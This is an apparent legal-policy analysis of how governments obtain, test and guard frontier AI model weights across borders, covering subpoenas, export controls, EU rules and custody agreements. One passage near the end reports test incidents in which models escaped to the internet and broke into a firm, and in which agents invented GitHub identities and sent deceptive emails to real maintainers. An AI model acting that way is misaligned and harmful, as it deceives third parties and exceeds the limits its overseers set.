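China requires tests before release, mainly of what a model writes. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A 2024 technical standard tells developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and to check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, of which 90% must be acceptable. Political content is a large part of the test. Officials usually have query access, putting their own questions to the model through accounts that the company supplies. They can also inspect a service, and the company must then explain its training data and algorithms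 and provide technical support. The 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model used only by its developer's staff, and the EU's rules probably don't either.

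## Reaching weights across borders

A government that wants weights stored in another country usually puts pressure on the company that controls them, because it can't send officials abroad to collect them. A US court can order a US developer to produce a copy that it keeps in Ireland, and the European Commission can fine a developer that stores its weights only in Virginia. The hardest cases arise when one government orders a developer to give access and another forbids it.

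### Weights that a US company keeps abroad

American courts can order a company to produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is. If the developer in the example case moved its weights to a server in Dublin, a subpoena served at its US headquarters would still reach them if the agency's statute covers weights. The agency should write "wherever stored" into the subpoena to avoid a dispute over their location.

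Most disputes are about whether the company controls the material. The federal appeals court for California and Washington State asks whether the company has a legal right to get it on demand. In *United States v. International Union of Petroleum and Industrial Workers* (1989), the court refused to make a union produce records that its local branches held, because the union had no such right. Courts in New York often accept a practical ability to get the material. A US developer that wholly owns an Irish subsidiary would nearly always have control under either test. The US sales office of a French developer probably would not, because it can't order its parent company to send the weights.

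Serving a subpoena directly on a foreign developer is difficult too. The FTC once mailed one to a French glassmaker's headquarters in Paris, and in *FTC v. Compagnie de Saint-Gobain-Pont-à-Mousson* (1980) an appeals court held that Congress had not authorised the agency to do that. A condition on selling in the United States, such as the ban on deployment in S. 2938, would work better.

An administrative warrant has no force outside the United States, so inspectors could not use one to enter a data centre in Dublin. But they could sit in the developer's California office while its staff run the model over their usual connection to Ireland. Courts have not settled whether that would count as a search abroad. The agency can avoid the question by asking the developer to run the test on a copy in the United States, since copying the weights takes only hours.

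### Microsoft's emails and the CLOUD Act

In 2013 federal agents investigating drug trafficking got a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails. Microsoft gave them the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on its servers in Dublin. An appeals court in New York sided with Microsoft in 2016 because it found no sign that Congress had meant the Stored Communications Act to apply abroad. The government took the case to the Supreme Court, but in March 2018, before the justices ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data). The government got a new warrant, and the Court declared *United States v. Microsoft Corp.* (2018) moot.

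The CLOUD Act requires companies that provide communications or cloud services to the public to disclose customers' data in their possession, custody or control, even if they store it outside the United States. The government still needs the same subpoena, court order or warrant as before, but a provider can no longer object that the data is abroad.

When a developer stores its own weights, the Act is mostly irrelevant. The developer may count as a provider for its customers' conversations with its chatbot, but its weights are neither a customer's communication nor a record about a customer. The agency therefore has to rely on its own statute and the ordinary control rule. A customer's private fine-tuned version might be different, because the developer arguably holds it on the customer's behalf.

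The CLOUD Act does matter when a cloud company stores the weights, because the developer is then the customer. A US cloud company could not refuse a valid demand on the ground that the weights are stored abroad. Other obstacles would remain, including encryption and the providers' insistence on a warrant. The Act also lets a provider challenge some demands that conflict with the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, such as Britain or Australia. That procedure covers only customers who are not US persons and live abroad, so a host could not use it for a US developer.

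### Blocking laws and the *Aérospatiale* test

Some countries have blocking laws, which forbid companies to give certain information to foreign authorities. France's, which dates from 1968, bans the supply of economic, industrial or technical documents as evidence for foreign court or administrative proceedings, except through treaty channels. Individuals face up to six months in prison and an €18,000 fine, though French courts have hardly ever convicted anyone. The French law may not cover a hacking test, since the testers want to learn what a model can do and may not be gathering evidence against anybody. China's Data Security Law is stricter, forbidding organisations to give foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies any data stored in China without official approval.

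Ireland has no law as broad as the French one, but EU rules apply there. Under Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, cloud companies must take steps to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data stored in the EU if disclosure would break EU or national law. Without a treaty, they may comply only with a reasoned, specific and proportionate demand that a foreign court can review. A narrow US subpoena that a judge has enforced might meet these conditions. The General Data Protection Regulation also restricts transfers of personal data to foreign authorities, and a developer might argue that its weights contain such data, because models can memorise parts of their training data. That argument would seem weak if the company routinely copied the same weights between its own offices.

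A blocking law does not stop a US judge from ordering production. The leading case is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987). A light aircraft had crashed in Iowa, and the injured people sued the two French state-owned companies that built and sold it. The companies argued that the plaintiffs had to request documents through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on gathering evidence abroad, and that French law forbade anything else. The Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that the French law did not take away an American court's power. It told judges to weigh the interests of both countries, and listed five considerations from a draft legal treatise:

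1. how important the material is to the case;
2. how specific the request is;
3. whether the material originated in the United States;
4. whether there is another way to get the information;
5. how far refusal would harm US interests, and how far compliance would harm the other country's.

In the example case, three factors favour the agency: the developer trained the model in the United States, the agency has named one version of it, and Ireland has little interest in keeping it from American testers. The fourth factor favours the developer if it has offered a hosted test, because the agency then has an alternative to taking the weights. Ordinary subpoena law does not make an agency use the least intrusive method, so a real conflict with foreign law gives the developer an argument it wouldn't have in a purely domestic case. A judge will be sceptical if the developer created the conflict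 by moving its weights abroad just after the agency contacted it.

A Chinese developer would face a more serious conflict between U.S. law and its own country's law, but it might still lose. In *Richmark Corp. v. Timber Falling Consultants* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld an order against a Chinese state-owned company that said China's secrecy laws barred it from describing its assets. The company owed fines of $10,000 a day for refusing. Such fines work only if the company has assets or customers in the United States.

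The official treaty routes are poorly suited to AI testing. The Hague Evidence Convention covers civil and commercial cases, and mutual legal assistance treaties mostly cover crimes. Requests under either usually take months.

### How the EU reaches a US developer

The AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A developer from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there, who keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. The representative has no copy of the weights, but it must resign if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act. A developer that refuses access could therefore lose its representative as well as face a fine.

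The Commission can use national courts in the EU to collect a fine from the developer's bank accounts there or its shares in a European subsidiary. It would struggle to collect in the United States, where courts traditionally refuse to enforce another government's penalties. A fine is therefore a serious threat to a developer with large sales in Europe, but little threat to one with no assets or sales there.

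The Commission could also try Section 1782 of Title 28 of the US Code, which lets a federal judge order a person in the United States to produce "a document or other thing" for use before a foreign tribunal. In *Intel Corp. v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the Commission counted as a tribunal when it decided competition cases. AMD had asked for Intel's documents to support its complaint in Brussels. The Court left it to the trial judge to decide whether to grant the request, and the judge refused. A judge would probably also refuse to send unreleased weights to Brussels, especially if the US government objected. A request for the developer's test reports, made once the Commission was preparing a decision on a fine, would have a better chance.

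### Does a foreign regulator's copy need a US licence?

Probably not under the general rules in December 2026, but the Commerce Department could change that for a single company with a letter.

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the list of controlled exports. According to a summary on JD Supra, the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more to any country, under a new entry, 4E091. It had exceptions for some transfers to close allies, including Ireland and Belgium.

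The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which adds that nobody had ever enforced it. The new rule removes entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). People often date the repeal to May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the old rule. But *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by Congress's auditor, GAO, concluded that the department had only begun the process of rescinding the rule, which "remains legally in effect" until that process ended.

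The 18-month gap may still matter to a developer that sent weights to a foreign server without a licence. After the auditors' decision, the law firm Pillsbury noted that the government has five years to bring an export case. A case seems unlikely because the department had publicly said it would not enforce the rule, but a developer on bad terms with the administration has reason to check what it sent and when.

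Since the repeal, the export regulations have had no separate entry for weights, but probably still cover them as unlisted technology, which a company can send to Belgium or Ireland without a licence. However, a version that testers have fine-tuned to write attacks might fall under older controls on intrusion software. The regulations also apply to American technology after it leaves the country, so sending a copy from Dublin to Brussels would count as a re-export.

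Testing on the developer's computers carries less risk under export rules. The department has historically held that a foreigner who uses software on a US server, without downloading it or receiving code or controlled technology, has received no export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The November rule narrows that position for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It does not affect a European regulator sending prompts. Handing over the weights, by contrast, is probably a release of technology, as Harvard Law Review also concludes. Hosted deep access falls between prompting and handing over the weights, because activations reveal more about a model's design than its answers do.

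The letter of 12 June made few of these distinctions and restricted all foreign access to two models. Its definition of foreign nationals included organisations as well as individuals, so it would have kept out foreign government testers too. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, although the company had shown the government its model before release and worked with officials on the risks. A developer that had promised the EU a test could therefore be barred within hours from providing it.

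### The unpublished framework and Britain's testers

The US government can also ask developers not to share a model. In September 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had reviewed them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. An official explained that the developers are American and that the administration had treated every new frontier model this way (Stan, 2026).

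That sounds like a standing rule, which would most obviously belong in the secret testing framework, but Conner points out that outsiders cannot check. About two weeks later the administration reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a report in the Telegraph. Developers can again give the British institute early access. The report did not mention the EU, whose testers are less welcome in Washington because they can fine companies.

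A request of this kind has no legal force by itself, and neither does an unpublished framework that a developer never agreed to. Confidentiality terms that the developer signed in return for a US review may bind it as a contract. A developer that also sells in the EU should insist on an exception for disclosures that foreign law requires, because otherwise it may have promised the US government confidentiality that EU law doesn't let it keep.

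### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Article 19.16 of the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which took effect in 2020, bars each government from requiring "the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software" owned by a company from another member country as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. It protects an algorithm expressed in that code in the same way. The article's second paragraph lets a regulator or court require the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

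If Congress passed S. 2938 and the Energy Department demanded a Canadian developer's code before the developer could sell its model to Americans, Canada could complain that handing over the code had become a condition of sale. The United States would answer that testing one named model is a specific examination. It would have a good case if the department chose models one at a time, gave reasons and kept the code secure. A rule that every developer must deposit its code before release looks much more like what the first paragraph forbids. Only governments can bring such a dispute under the agreement, so the developer would have to persuade Canada to bring one.

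The clause does not apply to the EU. The EU has accepted similar clauses in its agreements with Japan and Britain, but no trade agreement between the EU and the United States contains one. The United States stopped supporting a source-code rule in World Trade Organization talks in 2023, partly to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.

Weights are also probably not source code. People write source code and can read it, but nobody can read weights as instructions. Officials have generally treated the two as different. The EU's regulation on access to models and S. 2938 both list source code and weights separately. The US export list placed weights in its "technology" group, under number 4E091, and has a separate group for software.

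The stronger reading is that the clause doesn't cover weights, because it protects an algorithm only if it is "expressed in that source code", and the code that runs a model doesn't contain its weights. A developer could argue that the clause exists to protect the valuable secret inside a product, which in an AI model is the weights, and that weights, like an algorithm, determine how the program turns an input into an output. The clause would still protect the code that an agency needs to run a copy of the weights, so a weight transfer could conflict with the clause where a hosted test would not.

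### Weights in Ireland, a demand from Brussels and an objection from Washington

Suppose a US developer sells access to a model in the EU and keeps the weights on its own servers in Ireland. The European Commission formally demands deep access and a copy of the weights to find out whether the model can break into computer networks. The US government tells the developer not to comply.

Storing the weights in Ireland gives the Commission little advantage, because the AI Act doesn't let its officials enter a data centre and take them. They have to demand the weights from the developer, just as they would if the weights were in Virginia. The form of the American objection matters more than the location. A phone call from the White House would not legally excuse the developer from complying, and refusing would risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide sales. An export-control letter, however, would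 create a conflict between EU and US law. A wilful violation of the US controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, which could be billions of dollars for a set of frontier weights.

The developer's lawyers should therefore ask the US government to put its objection in writing and specify which kinds of access it covers. They should show the reply to the Commission, which must act proportionately and would find it hard to defend a large fine for obeying a criminal law. The EU could retaliate by adding the American controls to its blocking regulation, which already forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The developer's Irish subsidiary would then have to break either US or EU law.

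| Option | What the Commission gets | Position under US export law | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and fine-tuning on the developer's US servers | Most of what a hacking test needs | Best supported by past official opinions | A new letter could forbid it |
| Deep access on the servers in Ireland | Activations and modified versions | Arguably a release of technology, so a letter could easily require a licence | Hard to separate from access to the weights |
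| Joint test with CAISI | Scores and agreed transcripts | Safe, if the US government approves the terms | Both governments must agree |
| Licence for a copy | The weights | Lawful if granted | Can take up to 90 days, and officials have already objected |
| Refusal and a lawsuit in the EU | Nothing for now | No risk | The demand stays in force unless the court suspends it |
| Leaving the EU market | Nothing about later models | No risk | Lost sales, and possible fines for earlier breaches |

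The developer should start with the first option and run the test from the United States, even though the weights are already in Ireland. The department's opinions concerned software on US servers, and there is no reason to make its lawyers consider a new situation. The Commission would get a fine-tuning interface and a version of the model without safeguards, which is usually enough for a hacking test. It would still have a strong case for more access if the results suggested that the model was hiding an ability.

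If the US government objects even to queries, a joint test is the best way out. American and British government testers examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together in late 2024, before the split over access. CAISI's staff could operate the model while the Commission's experts supply the exercises and watch the results. Each side would keep its secret questions to itself, because the Commission's experts would not have US clearances and the Americans could pass European questions to the developer. The developer could make the offer to both governments in one letter:

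> "We will run Model X on our servers in Virginia for 15 working days. The Commission's experts may query and fine-tune the version with the fewest safeguards, and CAISI's staff may attend. No weights or code will leave our servers. Each government will keep its own test questions and receive the scores from its own tests, and the two may exchange results on terms they agree on. If either government objects, we ask it to give the legal basis for its objection in writing within five working days."

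## Protecting weights in government custody

An agency that takes a copy of the weights has to guard it for as long as it holds the copy. Federal law punishes officials who reveal trade secrets and helps keep weights out of public-records releases, but it does little to stop one part of the government from passing them to another. If the weights leak, the developer may recover little compensation. A written custody agreement can fill many of these gaps, and both sides should sign it before the developer transfers the copy.

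### Taking delivery

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential business information that it obtained from someone else. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that business information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Withholding it no longer requires proof that release would cause the owner substantial competitive harm. The Court left open whether the exemption applies without a promise.

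Weights should qualify as trade secrets even without a promise of confidentiality, but the promise protects the code and manuals that come with them. The agency's own test scores are a harder case because nobody outside the government supplied them. Congress could protect them through Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute requires or allows agencies to withhold. Under the text of FOIA in the *Statutory Appendix* filed in the *Argus Leader* case, a statute passed since 2009 must cite Exemption 3 by its paragraph number for the exemption to apply.

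An exemption permits an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler sued to stop a defence agency from releasing the company's reports on its employment of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act, the criminal law against leaks by officials, gave Chrysler a right to sue. But Chrysler could ask a court to set aside the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, on the ground that the release would violate the Trade Secrets Act. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to notify a company before such a release, so a developer should have time to go to court.

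A developer that hands over weights voluntarily can get stronger protection from a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard form for joint work between federal laboratories and outsiders. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a* bars disclosure of a partner's trade secrets. It also lets the laboratory protect the results of the joint research for up to five years as if the partner had supplied them. Those results would include the test scores, and five years is much longer than a frontier model usually stays ahead of its rivals.

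CAISI has signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for testing models while keeping the models and test questions confidential, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). Its agreements with developers seem to be looser. A spokesperson called those with Anthropic and OpenAI "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding) in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The statute defines a CRADA as "any agreement" in which both sides contribute resources to specified research, so a developer could argue that its MOU counts as one, but it would be safer to relabel the agreement as a CRADA than to have to argue the point after a leak.

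The developer should encrypt the copy and split the key with the agency, so that the agency's computers can decrypt the weights only when both sides supply their pieces. It can also fingerprint the copy by changing some of the weights by amounts too small to affect the tests. If the file later appears online, the developer can use the fingerprint to identify which copy leaked. The developer should then record the hash of the fingerprinted file, and the agency should check the file against that hash on arrival.

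### Storing the copy

The usual scale for grading storage comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. It describes 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the attacker that each should stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. criminal gangs and insiders;
4. routine operations by leading intelligence services;
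5. the top-priority operations of the most capable services.

RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that developers would probably need the government's help to get there. Google DeepMind's safety framework has since used RAND's levels to set its targets, and a group of engineers called the SL5 Task Force has been working on designs for level 5. Anthropic, which has its own scale, began in May 2025 to require two people to approve access to weights and to limit how fast data could leave its systems, but it did not aim to stop attackers with the resources of a state.

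A model that can break into power companies' computer systems would interest every intelligence service, so the agency should aim for at least level 4. That means keeping the model on an isolated network, giving access to as few users as possible and having the agency's own experts regularly try to break in.

An agency's copy of the weights adds to the total risk of theft even if it is stored very securely, because the developer keeps its own copy. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer's copy has a 2% chance of being stolen during the month and the agency's better-guarded copy has a 1% chance. The chance that a thief gets at least one of them is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or about 3%, up from 2% with the developer's copy alone. The government's security record suggests that the added risk would not be negligible.

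The 21.5 million personnel records that Giancarlo mentioned in the dispute over trading code were stolen from the Office of Personnel Management, which disclosed the theft in 2015. The thieves also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. They used a contractor's login details and went unnoticed for about a year.

The NSA's loss is closer to the example case, because the stolen files were weapons. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools. The following May, other attackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which struck more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The public still doesn't know how the group got the tools. The month the leaks began, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home about 50 terabytes of files over two decades, enough to hold 12 copies of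 the 4-terabyte model.

In July 2025 hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into the Energy Department, including the branch that maintains nuclear weapons. The department, which could receive weights under S. 2938, said the hackers reached only a very small number of systems. That October Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defence contractor, pleaded guilty to selling a Russian broker secret hacking tools built for the US government and its allies.

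Developers have had leaks too, but the two best-known weight leaks happened after the developer gave copies to others. Meta's first Llama model appeared online in March 2023, about a week after Meta started sending it to approved researchers. An employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an early Mistral model in January 2024. An agency with a copy would be in the same position as those researchers and that customer.

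Both sides have also let models under test reach systems outside the test. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Meta became the third developer to disclose such a case in August 2026. An outside testing company, Irregular, had misconfigured the test, and Meta's model got onto the internet and broke into another firm. In the UK AISI test where agents acted against real people, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They invented GitHub identities and sent deceptive emails to maintainers of real software. The institute had given them internet access on purpose and switched off important safeguards.

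A classified government site is probably better than a developer's office network at keeping out hackers. The Martin and Williams cases suggest that its weak point is people with authorized access, so limiting the number of users may protect the weights more than strengthening defenses against outsiders.

### Who may use the copy

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secret unless the law authorises it. Offenders face up to a year in prison and must be removed from their jobs, but prosecutions are rare. The Act punishes disclosure, so an official who runs the model for some other government purpose might not break it. It also doesn't cover most contractors' staff.

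Executive Order 14409 goes further on paper. The version in the Federal Register makes access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The order does not define "use", the important word for a developer worried about where its model will end up. The law firm WilmerHale expected the handling of weights and the identity of the recipients to require careful negotiation, and Ropes & Gray, another firm, advised developers to scrutinise the terms before opting in.

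Other instructions encourage officials to distribute the models widely. Section 2 of the same order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Three days later, according to the Congressional Research Service, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Neither document authorises anyone to repurpose weights supplied for a test, but an official who holds a copy and whose superiors want the model widely used will be tempted to do so.

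In 2000 Spectrum Sciences and Software, a small manufacturer, signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) to improve the conveyor on which the Air Force assembled bombs. The agreement limited access to Spectrum's secrets to people who needed them for the joint project and had signed a confidentiality agreement (Allegra 2011, *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Incorporated v. The United States*). Spectrum marked nearly all its drawings and stencilled its prototypes in bright orange paint. In 2002 the Air Force decided to buy a new conveyor by open competition, and staffed the purchasing team with people from the joint project, although others with similar skills were available. The engineer who wrote the specifications repeatedly disobeyed orders not to look at Spectrum's work. The Air Force then sent documents containing Spectrum's ideas to its competitors, one of which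 won the contract.

Spectrum sued in 2004 and won damages in 2011, more than $1.2 million according to Law360's *Spectrum Wins $1.2M From Air Force Over Info Release*. The case shows that a purpose limit can be enforceable, but that it is likely to fail if it depends on officials ignoring what they already know. The people who test a model should therefore not buy or build models afterwards.

**Intelligence and military users.** A purpose limit is hardest to maintain at the NSA, which would help test the model for hacking ability and also hacks foreign networks. The agency can't easily separate the two jobs if the same people do both. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. An intelligence or military office that wants to use the model should buy a licence,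 which would also avoid a takings claim.

A law-enforcement agency might want the testers' copy of the weights for its own investigation, or transcripts as evidence against the developer. It should have to seek this material from the developer with a subpoena or warrant, so that the developer can object. If it gets the material from the testers instead, it avoids the protections a court would apply.

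Some agencies lack the skill to run a frontier model and may need contractors. The Trade Secrets Act will rarely apply to contractors, so each one should sign its own agreement with the developer, which could then sue it directly. Contractors can also expose data that an agency has stored carefully. In 2019, hackers stole about 184,000 photographs of travellers that a Customs and Border Protection subcontractor had copied to its own network without permission.

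Nothing in the order suggests that its "trusted partners" need the weights, and they could use the model through an API. Neither the order nor any published rule explains who qualifies as a partner. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a partner does, and Axios found it unclear whether a foreign government could qualify. A custody agreement should bar the government from passing the weights to partners without the developer's written consent.

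### If the weights get out

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue someone who steals or misuses its trade secrets, but exempts "otherwise lawful activity" by a government body. Another statute lets owners claim payment when the government uses their inventions or works without permission. It covers patents, copyright and a few narrower rights but not trade secrets, and weights are probably protected only as trade secrets. The developer therefore has to look for a remedy in other laws.

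| What happened | Best route for the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agency plans to release the weights | Ask a court to block the release, as in *Chrysler* | The developer must hear about the plan in time |
| Another office used the copy | Sue for breach of contract, or claim a taking | A memorandum that binds nobody supports no contract claim |
| An official leaked it, or hackers stole it | Sue the government for negligence | Broad exceptions, including one for policy choices |
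| A contractor misused it | Sue the contractor over the trade secret | The contractor may not be able to pay |
| A rival is running it | Sue the rival over the trade secret | No use against a foreign spy agency |

A contract is the most dependable of these routes against the government itself. In a 2010 case involving a food company and the Marine Corps, the government argued that an agreement under which no money changes hands can't lead to damages. A federal judge rejected that argument and allowed the claim to go to trial, as Crowell & Moring's *Damages Available For Government Breach of CRADA* (2010) explains.

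Proving the amount is harder. Spectrum's expert put its loss at no less than $1,721,373, and the government's expert put it at $477,008. According to Seyfarth's *Court of Federal Claims Details How to Compute Damages for Misappropriation*, the judge asked what a willing buyer would have paid for the secret. He multiplied the number of conveyors the Air Force expected to buy by Spectrum's price and a reasonable profit, then reduced the result for risk. For an unreleased model, there would be no purchase plan from which to take the number of units.

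The developer also needs to find out about any leak. Federal agencies must report security incidents to the government's cybersecurity agency, and major ones to Congress within seven days, but these rules do not generally entitle the company whose secret was lost to be notified. The White House framework seems to have a related gap. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), it has no process for companies to report publicly on harm that a model causes before release, and the companies that saw it are mostly relying on memory for its terms. A developer should get any promise about its own weights in writing.

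### Deleting the copy

A promise to delete the weights by day 30 can conflict with the Federal Records Act, which forbids agencies to destroy records except under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. The weights may well be a record, because the agency receives them in the course of official business and bases an official finding on them. The agency should settle this before it takes delivery, either by getting a schedule that allows prompt deletion or by using the general schedule for material used only to produce a later record. It would keep the report, the scores and the hash.

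A FOIA request or an expected lawsuit can still delay the deletion or return of the weights. An agency must keep records that somebody has already requested under FOIA, even if it expects to refuse the request. It must also keep evidence once it expects a lawsuit, so a developer that sues over the test may force the agency to keep the copy the developer wants back. The agreement should therefore provide for a sealed, encrypted copy that goes to the court or back to the developer, with a duty to preserve it.

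Deletion is fairly simple if the weights were encrypted throughout. Destroying every copy of the key makes the stored file useless, and the agency can then shred the drives and cut power to the accelerators, which clears their memory. But nobody can prove that a second copy never existed, and the evidence that none did is indirect, mostly logs and a count of the drives.

### A custody agreement for the example case

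In this example, a judge has let the agency take a copy of Model X because no sealed environment at the developer's site would protect the agency's questions. The judge could make these terms a condition of the order, or the agency and the developer could sign them as a contract. The clause on logs is modeled on pesticide law, under which the Environmental Protection Agency records who receives a company's data and tells the company whom those recipients represent, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 7, §136h*.

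| Clause | Terms | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The agency will keep the weights in the room named in Annex A, on computers with no outside connection. It will make no other copy. | Someone asks to move the drives "temporarily"; the room gets a new network cable |
| People | Only the 12 people in Annex B may use the weights. For two years they will not buy, build or sell competing models. | The list grows without notice; two people share an account |
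| Logs | Each working day the agency will send the developer the names, times and amounts of data copied. The log will leave out the test questions. | Gaps or late logs; activity at 3 a.m. with no test planned; far more data than transcripts need |
| Permitted uses | The agency will use the weights only to measure Model X's hacking ability. No other office, contractor, partner or government may use them without the developer's written consent. | Another office asks for a demonstration; testers aim the model at real networks |
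| Breach notice | The agency will phone the developer's cleared contact within 24 hours of suspecting a loss, before it has confirmed the facts. | Nobody answers a practice call; officials describe an incident as "internal" |
| Deletion proof | By day 30 the agency will destroy the key and the drives while the developer watches, and sign a list of serial numbers. If the law requires a copy, a court will hold it sealed. | The serial numbers don't match the delivery list; the agency asks to keep a copy "for reference" |
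| Liability | This is a contract enforceable for money damages. The United States will pay proven losses up to a stated sum that Congress has already provided. | Agency lawyers call the document a memorandum; nobody can find the money in the budget |

The stated sum will probably be far less than the billions a leaked frontier model could cost its developer, and only a statute can cover the rest.

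The split key lets the developer act faster than it could through a lawsuit. If the computers restart every morning and need both pieces of the key to load the weights, the developer could withhold its piece on the day it sees a warning sign. The agency would reasonably object that it asked for a copy partly so that the developer couldn't stop the test. A neutral keyholder, such as a retired judge with a security clearance, could instead hold the developer's piece and decide within a day whether the test continues.
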